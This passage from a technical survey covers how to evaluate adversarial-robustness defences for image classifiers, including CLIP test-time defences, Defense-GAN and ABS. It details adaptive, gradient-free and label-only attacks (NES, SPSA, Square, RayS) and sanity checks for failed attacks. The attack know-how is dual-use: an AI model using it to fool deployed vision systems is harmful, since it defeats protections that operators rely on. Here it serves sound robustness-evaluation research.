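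*ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025) reports adaptive attacks on TTC with a budget of 4/255. TTC's average accuracy on six datasets fell from 16.5% under ordinary PGD to 1.3%. The stronger of the two attacks kept the embedding from moving much during the counterattack. Su and Balogh attribute this attack to Xing and colleagues, but the attack in Xing and colleagues' appendix maximises the classification loss after the counterattack. The discrepancy makes the experiment harder to reproduce, but the low accuracy is still a valid upper bound on the robust accuracy of the version of TTC they tested.

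Su and Balogh compared TTC with their own defence, ATAC, which has no inner optimisation. ATAC corrects an image's embedding using the differences between it and the embeddings of five flipped or rotated copies. Under ordinary PGD on 13 datasets, ATAC had 80.9% accuracy, far above its 60.2% on clean images. Su and Balogh explain that when an attack pushes an image directly away from its true class, the direction back can be inferred from the attack. When PGD targeted a chosen wrong class instead, average accuracy on six datasets fell from 81.4% to 35.4%. Under an adaptive attack, ATAC averaged 7.2% on six datasets, only two of which were among the previous six.

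### Tuning the prompts

Other defences for CLIP adjust the prompts instead of the image, representing them as lists of numbers that gradient descent can change. For each test image, *TAPT* (2024) tunes prompts for both the text and image encoders. According to Su and Balogh's summary, its objective combines low entropy over several views of the image with alignment of feature distributions.

Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *R-TPT*, start from an earlier method that minimises the entropy of the average prediction over many views. That entropy splits into two parts:

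H(p̄) = average of H(p_i) + average of KL(p_i ‖ p̄)

where p_i is the prediction for view i, p̄ is the average prediction, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how far each view disagrees with the average. R-TPT minimises only the first part, so it doesn't force clean-looking views to agree with views that the attack has corrupted. It then combines the predictions, giving more weight to views it considers reliable. Su and Balogh ran it with 64 views and one step of Adam. Under PGD with a budget of 4/255, it had 33.1% average accuracy on 13 datasets, compared with 19.7% for TTC.

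No adaptive re-evaluation of TAPT or R-TPT appears to have been published. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) describes attacks on undefended CLIP as the standard way to test such defences, and uses them for both TTC and R-TPT. The paper argues that a real attacker may have the public model without knowing which defence its operator has added. That is a legitimate threat model, but accuracy measured under it is weak evidence of robustness to an attacker who does know the defence. TTC lost almost all its accuracy when Su and Balogh gave the attacker that knowledge.

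An adaptive attack on R-TPT would have to account for both ways the image affects the combined prediction: directly, through the embeddings and reliability weights of its 64 views, and indirectly, through the tuned prompt. Adam's first step divides each gradient by its own size, so it moves every number in the prompt up or down by almost exactly the learning rate, here 0.005. A tiny change to the image usually doesn't change these directions, so the derivative through the prompt is usually close to zero.

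The attacker can therefore start by freezing the tuned prompt and differentiating only through the direct route. Larger changes to the image can reverse some of the prompt's movements, which the frozen gradient misses. To account for this, the attacker can borrow from the greedy attack, keeping the prompts that the defence produced for several earlier perturbations and looking for a perturbation that fools the model with all of them. The attacker can also treat the Adam step as an ordinary gradient step on the backward pass, so that the gradient includes the indirect route again. If the views are random, each attack step should average over several sets of views.

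Attacking TAPT takes more work because its image prompts also change how the encoder processes the picture. The attacker would have to differentiate through the adapted encoder and, if the tuning takes several smooth steps, unroll those steps. *SS-TPT* (2026) scores the quality of each view and uses the scores both to tune the prompts and to make the prediction, so an attack would have to include the scores in both places.

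Computing time is not a good reason to skip such a test. Su and Balogh found that R-TPT took 916 seconds to classify 1,000 images on one graphics card. An attack with 100 steps and ten sets of views per step needs 1,000 runs of the defence for each image. At that speed, attacking 100 images would take about 25 hours, plus the time for the backward passes.

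## Checking the result against attacks that use no gradients

All the attacks described so far follow a gradient, and a wrong gradient can make a weak defence look strong. A gradient-free attack runs the complete defence on many slightly different images and uses only the outputs, so it does not need the derivative of the inner optimisation. If it fools the defence on images where the gradient attack failed, the gradient attack was too weak. The evaluator learns much less if the gradient-free attack also fails, because such attacks need many runs of the defence, and random or flattened scores can defeat them too.

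### Estimating a gradient from the scores

The simplest method, finite differences, compares the loss when one colour value of one pixel is raised slightly with the loss when it is lowered by the same amount. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of these values, so estimating one gradient takes 6,144 runs of the defence.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, reduced this number with natural evolution strategies (NES), which changes all the channels at once in random directions:

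∇ₓ L(x) ≈ (1 / 2nσ) Σ [ L(x + σu_i) − L(x − σu_i) ] u_i

Each of the n directions u_i is a list of Gaussian random numbers, and σ sets how far the image moves along each one. A direction gets more weight the more the loss rises along it. The sum estimates the gradient of the loss averaged over Gaussian noise around the image. This average is smooth even where the loss itself has steps, so NES can find a slope where backpropagation returns zero. The attack then takes ordinary PGD steps using this estimate.

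Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) is almost the same method, except that every entry of a direction is +1 or −1. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues used it in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018), with 8,192 directions per step and at most 100 steps. At two runs per direction, that is up to about 1.6 million runs per image, although many of their attacks succeeded within ten steps.

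The number of directions matters because most random directions in a large space have little effect on the loss. If the loss is nearly linear over the distance σ, the cosine of the angle between the true gradient and an estimate from n directions is about √(n/(n + D)) for an image with D channels. The cosine is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. For a CIFAR-10 image, 8,192 directions give a cosine of 0.85, and 25 directions give 0.09.

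An attack with too small a budget can make a model look much more robust than it is. Uesato and colleagues attacked an undefended ImageNet classifier with SPSA, using up to 300 steps. Its accuracy under attack was 29% with a batch size of 256, 2% with 2,048 and 0% with 8,192. An older method, which estimates the gradient one coordinate at a time, still left accuracy at 10% with the largest batch size.

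### Random search on the scores

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) does not estimate gradients. The attack, which is also the gradient-free part of AutoAttack, starts by adding vertical stripes one pixel wide, with every channel at the limit of the budget. It then picks a square at a random position and sets each colour channel inside it to the upper or lower limit. It keeps the change if the true class's lead over the highest-scoring wrong class shrinks, and otherwise discards it.

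The squares shrink as the attack goes on. If the first square covers 5% of a CIFAR-10 image, the side length falls from 7 pixels to 1 over the usual budget of 10,000 queries. Each query is one run of the classifier. Squares suit convolutional networks, which process an image in small square patches. On an ordinary ImageNet classifier, the attack needed a median of 11 queries.

Square can also match the best gradient attacks on robust models, but it needs many queries. On the adversarially trained digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues, it left 88.25% accuracy, compared with 88.13% under the strongest known white-box attack. To get this result, Andriushchenko and colleagues ran it 50 times with 20,000 queries per run, or a million queries for every image that withstood it.

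### Using only the predicted label

Label-only attacks, also called decision-based or hard-label attacks, use the predicted label but not the scores. The earliest effective one was the boundary attack, from *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017). It starts from an image that the classifier mislabels and moves towards the original in small random steps, rejecting any step that restores the correct label. The image gradually moves along the decision boundary to a point closer to the original.

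Chen and Gu (2020) designed *RayS*, a faster search under the maximum norm. RayS searches only directions in which every channel rises or falls by the same amount. It reverses the signs in one block of channels at a time, starting with large blocks, and keeps a reversal if it brings the decision boundary closer.

In the two-pixel model, suppose RayS starts by lowering both pixels of (1, 0.6). The gap between them stays at 0.4, so the label never changes. RayS then switches to raising the second pixel while still lowering the first, and the label changes once each has moved by slightly more than 0.2. A binary search needs about ten queries to locate this distance to within 0.001. If RayS next tries raising both pixels, it first checks the label at the current best distance, a step that avoids most of the binary searches. The model still predicts A there, so RayS drops the direction after a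 single query.

Labels carry much less information than scores. Ilyas and colleagues needed a median of 11,550 queries to get an ImageNet image classified as a chosen wrong class when they could see scores, and 2.7 million when they could see only the top label. RayS needs far fewer queries than that early label-only method, but each query still shows only which side of the decision boundary an image is on.

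### When every query runs a search

Each query to a defence that optimises at inference time triggers a complete inner optimisation. Chen and colleagues needed 50 searches per step for NES and one for their gradient attack, so a 75-step attack takes 3,750 searches with NES instead of 75.

They put the computation for NES at about 100 times that of the gradient attack on Defense-GAN, and nearly 90 times on ABS. If NES had used the same encoder as the gradient attack, both ratios would have been about 50.

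Even 50 searches per step give a poor estimate of the gradient. If they form 25 pairs, the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is about 0.15 for the 1,024-pixel images in these experiments. NES did less damage than the inversion attack, but with so few directions it probably would have done less even if the inversion attack's gradient had been mediocre.

Schott and colleagues found ABS harder to attack with finite differences, because each gradient needed at least 785 evaluations. Each evaluation runs ten searches of 50 Adam steps, so one gradient takes about 392,500 Adam steps, compared with 500 for the fixed-latent gradient. They also tried NES, which did no better than finite differences and sometimes worse.

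### What agreement and disagreement show

A gradient attack has strictly more information than a gradient-free attack on the same defence, so it should succeed more often. If it succeeds less often, either the gradient is bad or the attack uses it badly, for instance with too few steps or an unsuitable loss. In both cases, the robust accuracy measured with the gradient attack is too high.

PixelDefend is the clearest example among defences that search at test time. Uesato and colleagues measured 75% accuracy under perturbations computed on the undefended classifier. SPSA on the complete defence reduced this to 10%, close to the 9% that Athalye and colleagues reached with an approximate gradient. The two unrelated attacks therefore gave nearly the same accuracy, although the implementations differed and the SPSA figure comes from only 100 images. The defence's slowness limits how long an attack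 can run, and Uesato and colleagues warned that a longer one might find more adversarial examples.

In a sound evaluation, a gradient-based attack such as PGD should lower accuracy more than a gradient-free attack such as SPSA. Uesato and colleagues measured 51% accuracy for an adversarially trained model under SPSA and 47% under PGD, and SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports a similar pattern, with 64.9% under SPSA and 61.1% under PGD, and few images on which SPSA found the stronger perturbation. Comparing the attacks image by image is more informative than comparing averages, because a gradient-free attack that does worse on average could still break many images that the gradient-based attack missed.

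The choice of gradient-free attack can determine whether the check works. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested a digit classifier under a Euclidean budget, although Mądry and colleagues had trained it using the maximum norm. The table gives its accuracy at a budget of 2.0, with 10,000 queries for each gradient-free attack.

| Attack | Type | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, one start | Gradient | 79.6% |
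| PGD, 100 starts | Gradient | 59.8% |
| SignHunter | Scores | 95.9% |
| SimBA | Scores | 87.6% |
| Bandits | Scores | 80.1% |
| Square | Scores | 16.7% |

An evaluator who checked PGD against any of SignHunter, SimBA or Bandits would have concluded that 79.6% was about right. Bandits estimates gradients from scores, so a loss that is nearly flat around the image can make it fail, just as it does PGD. SignHunter failed because it tries only the corners of a cube that fits inside the Euclidean budget. Schott and colleagues found the same weakness using only the classifier's predicted labels. The boundary attack fooled this classifier at a median distance of 1.4, whereas the original paper reported more than 5.

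### A defence that flattens its scores

*Combating Adversaries with Anti-adversaries* (Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues, 2022) proposed a defence that reverses the attacker's procedure. It changes the image to make the static model more confident in the class it already predicts, then classifies the changed image. The usual version takes two sign steps of 0.15 each, almost five times the attacker's budget.

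The defence increases confidence in the predicted class, which does not change the label. Croce and colleagues point out that it therefore has the same decision boundary as the static model, apart from rare numerical exceptions. However, it raises the model's confidence to a very high level almost everywhere, so a score-based attack gets barely any information about whether a change has moved the image closer to the boundary.

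The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for the strongest of the static models. The last two rows come from Croce and colleagues and the others from the original paper.

| Attack | What it uses | Static model | With the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | Mostly gradients | 60.5% | 79.2% |
| Square | Scores | 66.2% | 80.7% |
| Bandits | Scores | 71.5% | 87.4% |
| NES | Scores | 80.1% | 86.9% |
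| RayS, 10,000 queries | Labels | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| APGD on the static model | Gradients of the static model | 63.7% | 63.7% |

Three gradient-free attacks supported the claim of 79.2%, but their results were misleading because all three relied on the model's scores. RayS doesn't use the scores, and the defence made no difference against it. RayS also needed no knowledge of the static model, so the defence doesn't protect against an outsider who can submit images and read the labels.

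These checks overestimate robustness even on the static model, where nothing obstructs them. The model's accuracy was 80.1% under NES and 66.6% under RayS, but 60.5% under AutoAttack.

Alfarra and colleagues had also run label-only attacks, and measured 86.0% accuracy under them both with and without the defence. Clean accuracy was 88.0%, so the attacks had hardly worked. Croce and colleagues suspect that the attacks were used incorrectly or run for too few iterations. AutoAttack had already broken many more of the images on the static model, which has no defence, so the label-only result on that model was enough to expose the problem.

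Alfarra and colleagues concede that any perturbation that fools the static model also fools the defence. They call the static model's robust accuracy a lower bound for the defence's, but their argument makes it an upper bound, because the defence fails on at least the same images. They consider an attacker who exploits this the least realistic and argue that robustness to score-based attacks has practical value. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, one simple score-based attack needs more queries against the defence. That may hold for attackers who use scores, but RayS shows that attackers do not need them.

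Several recent defences specifically target score-based attacks, including *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) and *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026). For example, multiplying all the scores by a random positive number makes them hard to compare between queries but never changes a label. An inference-time optimisation can have the same effect even if it wasn't designed to, so an evaluator should run at least one label-only attack as well as Square.

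### The evaluation of ABS

Schott and colleagues tested ABS with an unusually wide range of attacks. The table gives the median Euclidean distance to the nearest adversarial digit that each attack found, with pixel values from 0 to 1. A larger distance means a weaker attack. DeepFool repeatedly steps to where the boundary would be if the classifier were linear.

| Attack | ABS | Binary ABS |
|---|---|---|
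| Perturbations from other networks | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| PGD, estimated gradients | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| Latent descent | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Boundary attack | 2.6 | 6.0 |
| DeepFool, estimated gradients | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Best attack for each image | 2.3 | 1.3 |

For ABS, three different attacks gave medians between 2.4 and 2.7. Latent descent, which Schott and colleagues had designed for this model, was not the strongest. Taking the best attack for each image lowered the median only to 2.3. This agreement is reassuring, but none of the attacks used the full margin gradient, so all of them may overestimate the model's robustness. The inversion attack later beat latent descent on another ABS model, which also suggests that a better attack could lower the median below 2.3.

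Binary ABS, which rounds every pixel to 0 or 1, shows that an attack designed for a defence can still make it look more robust than it is. Latent descent needed a median perturbation of 2.6, twice the 1.3 that all the attacks achieved together. With perturbations limited to 1.5, the model was 97% accurate under latent descent but 39% accurate under the combined attacks. The boundary attack did even worse than latent descent. If Schott and colleagues had relied on these two attacks, Binary ABS would have appeared about as robust as ABS.

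Rounding probably explains the difference. A pixel affects the prediction only when it crosses 0.5, so most of the perturbation has no effect when an attack moves every pixel slightly towards another digit. Schott and colleagues repeated the estimated-gradient attacks with several step sizes. If the step is large enough to move a pixel across 0.5, the estimate includes the effect of flipping that pixel, which a derivative can't capture.

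### A lower bound on the distance

Attacks can only show that a perturbation of some size is enough. Schott and colleagues derived a lower bound, a size below which no perturbation should work. The bound combines a limit on how fast the true class's likelihood can fall with a limit on how fast a wrong class's likelihood can rise. The second limit holds because moving the image by a distance ε brings it at most ε closer to any picture that the wrong class can produce. No attack can succeed until the perturbation is large enough for the two limits to meet.

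The mean of this bound over the test images was 0.690 for ABS and 0.601 for Binary ABS. The calculation assumes that the search finds the closest picture each wrong class can produce. If it misses a closer one, the stated bound is too high. Schott and colleagues repeated the search with different random seeds and estimated the error at 0.005, but that estimate doesn't account for closer pictures that every search missed.

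The lower bound of 0.69 and the best attack's distance of 2.3 do not necessarily bracket the true distance for ABS, because 0.69 is a mean and 2.3 is a median. The lower bound and the best attack do bracket the true distance for a single image, and the same holds when both figures are means or both are medians. Suppose three images have true distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 3.0, and the lower bounds are exact. The mean lower bound is then 1.1, well above the median distance of 0.2.

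Schott and colleagues reported the mean of their lower bounds so that readers could compare it with an earlier guarantee of 0.48 for another model. They had to use medians for the attacks because they count a failed attack as an infinite distance, so a single failure would make the mean infinite. The median lower bound and the attack medians together would have bracketed the true median distance.

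### Newer attacks

Most recent work tries to reduce the number of queries, which is necessary when the defence is slow. *Superpixel Attack* (2025) uses scores, as Square does, but bases the areas it changes on the image itself. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) aims to attack each image separately with as few queries as possible.

Label-only attacks have more room for improvement, because the label changes only at the boundary. *ADBA* (2024) avoids most binary searches by comparing two directions at the same distance. If only one of them changes the label, that direction is better, and the attack can choose it without locating the boundary exactly. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) speeds up the search over directions, and *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack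 with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) estimates the sign of the gradient with fewer queries. *GuidedRay* (2026) addresses the harder task of reaching a chosen wrong class, starting from examples of that class.

*Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) may describe the most promising attack of this kind for testing these defences. The attack uses gradients from a substitute model to suggest directions, then checks them with labels from the real target. An evaluator can use the static model as the substitute, whereas a real attacker may have to train one. Code is public for both the attack and the methods it was compared with.

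### Planning the check for a slow defence

Croce and colleagues recommend Square and RayS for checking defences of this kind. The usual 10,000 queries are a reasonable target for each attack, but at Defense-GAN's 0.68 seconds per prediction they take almost two hours per image. A hundred images run one after another would take about eight days per attack.

The evaluator can save time by running the gradient-free attacks only on images that the gradient attack failed to break. Suppose the gradient attack leaves 600 of 1,000 images correctly classified, and the evaluator draws 100 of these at random. If Square and RayS together break 15 of them, robust accuracy is about 60% × 0.85 = 51%. If they break none, the evaluator can be 95% confident that they would break fewer than about 3% of the 600, which would lower robust accuracy by less than two percentage points.

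That second result means little unless the attacks work in the first place, so the design needs two controls:

- Run the same attacks with the same budget on the static model, where queries are fast and a strong gradient attack supplies the expected answer. This would have exposed the faulty label-only test of the anti-adversary defence.
- Attack about 25 images that the gradient attack has already broken on the full defence. If Square and RayS break only five of them, their failure on the other images is weak evidence.

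Running 1,000 queries on each of the 100 images takes about 19 hours on Defense-GAN. The evaluator can then extend the attack to 10,000 queries on the images where it is still making progress, and report accuracy at several budgets. If accuracy is still falling at the largest budget, the attack needed more queries. Starting from the gradient attack's best perturbation instead of the clean image also saves queries and tests whether the gradient attack had stalled.

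NES and SPSA amplify the noise of random defences because they divide a small difference between two scores by a small distance. If random starts make the loss vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, and σ is 0.01, the noise in each estimated slope has a standard deviation of about 7. The evaluator can remove most of this noise by using the same random numbers for both runs in a pair, then draw new numbers for the next pair. As with other attacks on random defences, the evaluator has to test the final images from Square and RayS on fresh runs.

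For defences that adapt to a whole batch, such as dent, the evaluator shouldn't put the queries for one image into a single batch to save time. The defence would then adapt to dozens of near-copies of that image, and the scores would come from a model that the deployed system never uses.

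## Testing whether the gradient attack has failed

If a gradient-free attack breaks images that the gradient attack missed, the evaluator knows that something is wrong with the gradient attack but not what. Quicker tests of the gradient attack can often locate the fault. The first takes less than a minute even on a slow defence, so it makes sense to run it before any full-length attack.

### Comparing the gradient with real changes in the loss

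A correct gradient predicts how much the loss changes when the image moves a little. To test the prediction, the evaluator picks a random direction u, with every entry +1 or −1, and compares two numbers:

u · ∇ₓL(x) and [ L(x + hu) − L(x − hu) ] / 2h

The first comes from the attack code, and the second from two runs of the complete defence. Testing twenty directions takes 40 runs, or about 27 seconds on Defense-GAN.

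In the two-pixel model, suppose the defence stops its search for class A after five steps and the attacker uses the fixed-latent gradient, (0.78, 1.2). Along (1, 1), this gradient predicts a slope of 1.98, but the measured slope is 1.69. Along (1, −1), it predicts −0.42, but the measured slope is −0.71. The predicted slope is too steep in the first case and too shallow in the second, so the gradient's direction is wrong. If every prediction were off by the same factor, only the gradient's length would be wrong, which would not affect an attack that uses only the gradient's signs.

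Both runs must use the same random seed, the same starting point for the inner search, the same number of inner steps and the same other images in the batch. With a stopping rule, one run may take 40 steps and the other 41, and the extra step can hide the effect of moving the image.

If the distance h is too small, rounding error distorts the slope. In single precision, a loss near 1 has a rounding error of about 10⁻⁷, which produces an error in the slope of about 10⁻⁴ when h is 10⁻³, but about 10⁻¹ when h is 10⁻⁶. A long search can amplify rounding errors, so it is best to try several values of h and look for a range where the slope stays steady.

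This check should expose missing second derivatives like those in the CLIPure evaluation, but a correct gradient can still be useless. Binary ABS rounds every pixel, so for almost any image the exact gradient and the slope measured over a tiny distance are both zero. The evaluator should therefore repeat the comparison with h as large as an attack step, such as 2/255. This is also a fairer test of BPDA, which doesn't try to match the exact derivative. If the predicted and measured changes are unrelated at that distance, the attack needs a different approximation.

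The measured slopes can replace the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues did this for k-winners-take-all, a defence that sets all but the k largest activations in a layer to zero, which makes the loss jump constantly. They estimated a smoothed gradient from 20,000 small perturbations at each of 100 PGD steps, and accuracy fell from 50.0% to 0.16%. This attack requires two million runs per image, which would be infeasible if each run included a slow inner search.

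### Checking both searches for convergence

Next, the evaluator doubles the number of inner steps and checks whether the inner loss or the class scores change. This check is worth repeating on images from the middle of an attack, because a search that converges quickly on clean images may not converge on perturbed ones. An unfinished search invalidates implicit differentiation and the fixed-latent gradient for ABS, but not unrolling. If a longer search changes many predictions on attacked images, some of the apparent robustness may come from search errors, as it did with Defense-GAN.

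*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends checking the outer search by plotting the loss for single images over the attack steps. The loss should move in the attacker's favour at most steps, and a smaller step size may help if it doesn't. Doubling the number of steps should not make the attack succeed on more images. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, gradient attacks usually converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, although the paper cites a case that needed a million.

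If a defence runs an inner optimisation, the loss plotted at each attack step has to come from a new search rather than reuse codes from earlier steps. If the defence is random, the evaluator should first fix the random numbers and confirm that the attack succeeds, then reintroduce the randomness gradually.

### Warning signs in the results

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of obfuscated gradients. One is that a gradient-free attack succeeds more often than a gradient attack. The other four can be checked with only the gradient attack or random noise.

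If a single-step attack beats an iterative one, the iterative attack has probably got stuck. This is more likely when the defence runs its own optimisation, because later attack steps may reach images where that optimisation jumps between solutions. But the iterative attack's steps may simply be too small. Ten steps of half a level each change a pixel by at most 5 levels, while a single large step can use a full budget of 8. The iterative attack may also have found an adversarial image and then moved on to one that doesn't fool the model.

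With no limit on the perturbation, accuracy should fall to 0%, since the attacker could submit a picture of something else. Samangouei and colleagues' unlimited attack on Defense-GAN rarely fooled their strongest model, which was a sign that the attack had failed. A limited perturbation budget also works for this test if it is large enough. A perturbation of 0.5 per channel can turn any image solid grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. Tramèr and colleagues noticed a defence with a reported accuracy of nearly 40% at that budget, and a better attack cut its accuracy to 5% with a budget of only 0.031.

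Unlimited attacks can also fail because their steps are too small to change the image enough, or because the inner search fails on images unlike any in its training data. To distinguish these problems from robustness, the evaluator can start the attack from an image of another class. If the defence labels that image correctly, the attack has already succeeded, and the evaluator can then move back towards the original image to find where the gradient stops being useful.

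If the gradient attack is working, random sampling shouldn't find adversarial images that it missed. Athalye and colleagues suggest drawing 100,000 or more samples within the perturbation budget. On Defense-GAN, 100,000 samples would take about 19 hours per image, so the evaluator can test only a few images this way. A randomised defence can cause a false alarm because it sometimes mislabels even the clean image. To check for this, the evaluator can run the clean image the same number of times and compare the error rates.

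An attack with a larger perturbation budget should succeed on more images. If it doesn't, the step size may not have grown with the budget, or the test set may be too small to show a difference. If the defence is deterministic and the attack returns the best image it finds, starting the larger-budget attack from the smaller one's result guarantees that it does at least as well.

### Six automatic indicators

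Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned similar ideas into measurements that software can make.

| Indicator | When it raises an alarm | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or its computation fails | BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | The loss changes by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points within a distance of 0.001 | Average over noise |
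| Silent success | The attack finds an adversarial image but returns a harmless one | Return the best image |
| Incomplete optimisation | At least 1% of the total improvement in the loss comes in the last ten steps | More or larger steps |
| Transfer failure | The perturbation fools the simplified model but not the defence | Include the missing parts in the attack |
| Unconstrained attack failure | An attack with no limit fails | Change the loss |

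The evaluator runs the first two checks on about ten images before attacking, the next three after the attack, and the last if the attack still fails without an explanation. Pintor and colleagues found the silent success fault in the PGD code of four widely used attack libraries.

The indicators were tested on seven published defences whose original evaluations were known to be wrong. Every evaluation triggered at least one indicator. Repairing the attacks as suggested reduced accuracy under attack from between 32% and 95% to 9% or lower for all seven defences. One repair only raised the number of PGD steps from 10 to 100, which reduced accuracy from 48% to 0%. Each test used 100 images.

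The first indicator would detect Defense-GAN's zero gradient, but none of the six would directly detect a gradient that is nonzero but wrong. This fault is likely when the image enters the read-out directly, and comparing the gradient with measured slopes checks for it. Transfer failure is also ambiguous, since perturbations computed on the static model may fail because the attack ignored the inner search or because the search removes them.

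Running an attack without a perturbation limit can also raise a false alarm, because an attack can apparently fail far from the original image and still work well within the usual budget. Pintor and colleagues ran APGD without a limit on an adversarially trained model by Carmon and colleagues, and it failed on three or four of ten images, depending on the loss. They called this evaluation and five similar ones unreliable. But when Yao, Bielik and colleagues, in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, searched automatically for a stronger attack on a model from the same paper, they lowered its accuracy only from 59.53% to 59.51%.

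### Passing the checks is not proof

Athalye and colleagues warned that their signs of obfuscated gradients might not cover every case, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* describes its own checklist as "neither necessary nor sufficient". Developers still began to present passing these checks as evidence that their defences did not obfuscate gradients.

*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gave a counterexample using an existing defence, parametric noise injection. This defence adds Gaussian noise to a network's weights or activations and learns during training how much noise to add. Its developers had reported that it showed none of the five signs.

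Popovic and colleagues trained networks with and without the noise on 100 ImageNet classes. With a budget of 4/255, the network without noise had 50.94% accuracy under ten-step PGD. Adding noise to the weights appeared to raise this to 60.60%. When the attack averaged 25 gradients per step, accuracy fell to 44.50%, so the noise had made the network less robust. All five versions of the defence did worse than the network without noise under this attack.

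Popovic and colleagues took the claim that the defence passes the checklist from the original paper, and did not report repeating the five checks on their own networks. Such a defence could still pass, because noisy gradients are right often enough for more steps and larger budgets to help, and for PGD to beat random sampling. The checks detect gradients that fail badly, but the noise here only had to weaken the attack by about 16 points. An inner search with random starts could have the same effect. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding EoT to the checklist, but note that even this may not cover every case.

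Researchers still use the five signs to argue that their gradient attacks have not failed. The 2026 supplement to *Your Classifier Can Do More*, which presents a classifier that can also generate images, checks two of them. Accuracy falls from 80.28% to 2.29% as the perturbation budget grows from 4/255 to 32/255, and it is lower after 50 steps of APGD (64.32%) than after one (68.43%). The supplement also checks for reliance on random gradients, which is not one of the five signs. It states that PGD with EoT is at least as strong as standard PGD, but its table compares EoT only with APGD, and APGD was slightly stronger at every budget.

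The supplement also reports 90.52% accuracy under FAB, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack. This is about the same as the model's 90.39% on clean images, so FAB failed almost completely. Perturbations computed on another model reduced accuracy to 39.06%, far below the 64.46% under APGD. That would be a clear sign of obfuscation if the budgets were equal, but the table doesn't give the budget for this test. It was probably larger, because a standard adversarially trained model did even worse in the same test, at 22.57%.

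### Planting an adversarial example

All these checks look for symptoms. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, proposed testing the attack on a problem with a known answer. They alter the defended model so that an adversarial example must exist, then see whether the attack finds one. For each test image, the procedure is as follows:

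1. Draw 999 random images from inside the budget and one from a corner, where every channel has changed by the full amount.
2. Run the network on these and the clean image, and record the activations just before its last layer.
3. Train a new last layer with two classes, one for the corner image and the other for all the rest. Skip the test image if the layer can't separate them perfectly.
4. Run the original attack, with its original settings, on the new model.

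The corner image is a guaranteed adversarial example. Zimmermann and colleagues require the attack to succeed on at least 95% of test images. They also try random sampling, because a test it can pass is too easy. Moving the decision boundary closer to the corner image makes the test harder. They advise starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack almost always succeeds. If random sampling then does about as well, the attack has failed the test.

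The original evaluations of 11 of 13 published defences failed the test. In one, the attack found the planted example only 4% of the time. The code let the network's batch normalisation statistics change during the attack, so the model kept changing, much as dent's does by design. Freezing the statistics and raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 gave a perfect test score, and the defence's accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less.

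Two faulty evaluations passed the test. In the first, random sampling succeeded more than 75% of the time, and Zimmermann and colleagues could not make the test harder. In the second, the attack tried to move each image away from its predicted class instead of its true class, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test can't detect this fault because the altered model makes no mistakes on clean images.

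None of the 13 defences optimises at test time, and the test needs some changes for defences that do. For a purifier, the evaluator has to run the search on all 1,001 images before training the new layer. On Defense-GAN, these searches would take about 11 minutes per test image. The search may also make the corner image almost identical to the others, in which case the new layer can't separate them and the evaluator has to skip that test image. If this happens often, it is better to plant an image that differs from the original in ways the generator can reproduce.

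If the purifier is random, the new two-class layer should train on the outputs of several purifier runs for each image, and the planted image has to fool the model on fresh runs too. For a defence such as dent, which adapts the model to its own predictions, the original last layer should stay in place during adaptation, with the two-class layer used only for the final prediction. Otherwise the altered model would adapt differently from the real one.

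Zimmermann and colleagues say that the test may be difficult or impossible to adapt to classifiers that, like ABS, compare likelihoods under generative models. The evaluator can run a simpler version by subtracting a constant from a wrong class's loss, which leaves the search and its gradients unchanged. In the two-pixel model, the original image at (1, 0.6) has a margin of 0.512. With a budget of 0.1 per pixel, the margin falls to 0.256 at (0.9, 0.7). Subtracting 0.3 from class B's loss makes that second point adversarial but leaves the original image in class A.

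An attack that follows the signs of the full margin gradient reaches (0.9, 0.7) and passes. Latent descent with signs ends at (0.9, 0.5), where the altered margin is still 0.148, and fails. On real digits, the evaluator could set the constant using the smallest margin among 1,000 random corners. A good attack should meet that target easily, so passing would be only weak evidence that the attack works, but failing would suggest a serious problem with it.

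### Automating the search for attacks

Yao and colleagues automated part of the design of adaptive attacks in 2021, although Tramèr and colleagues held that it cannot be automated. Their tool, Adaptive AutoAttack, first tries removing layers or replacing their gradients with one of three BPDA approximations. It then searches over attack algorithms, settings and losses, testing 64 candidates on a small sample of images and retesting the best quarter on larger samples. It repeats this search on the images it has not yet broken, usually until it has a sequence of three attacks.

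The tool broke between 3.0% and 50.8% more of the images than AutoAttack on 10 of 24 defences and did about as well on the others. The time limit matters a lot for slow defences. Each attack normally had 0.5 to 3 seconds per image, and at Defense-GAN's speed three seconds allow only four predictions. On an adversarially trained network with k-winners-take-all, the tool lowered accuracy to 63.56% with the normal limit and to 17.70% with 30 seconds. The search space also doesn't include unrolling or implicit differentiation of an inner search, so an expert would have to add them.

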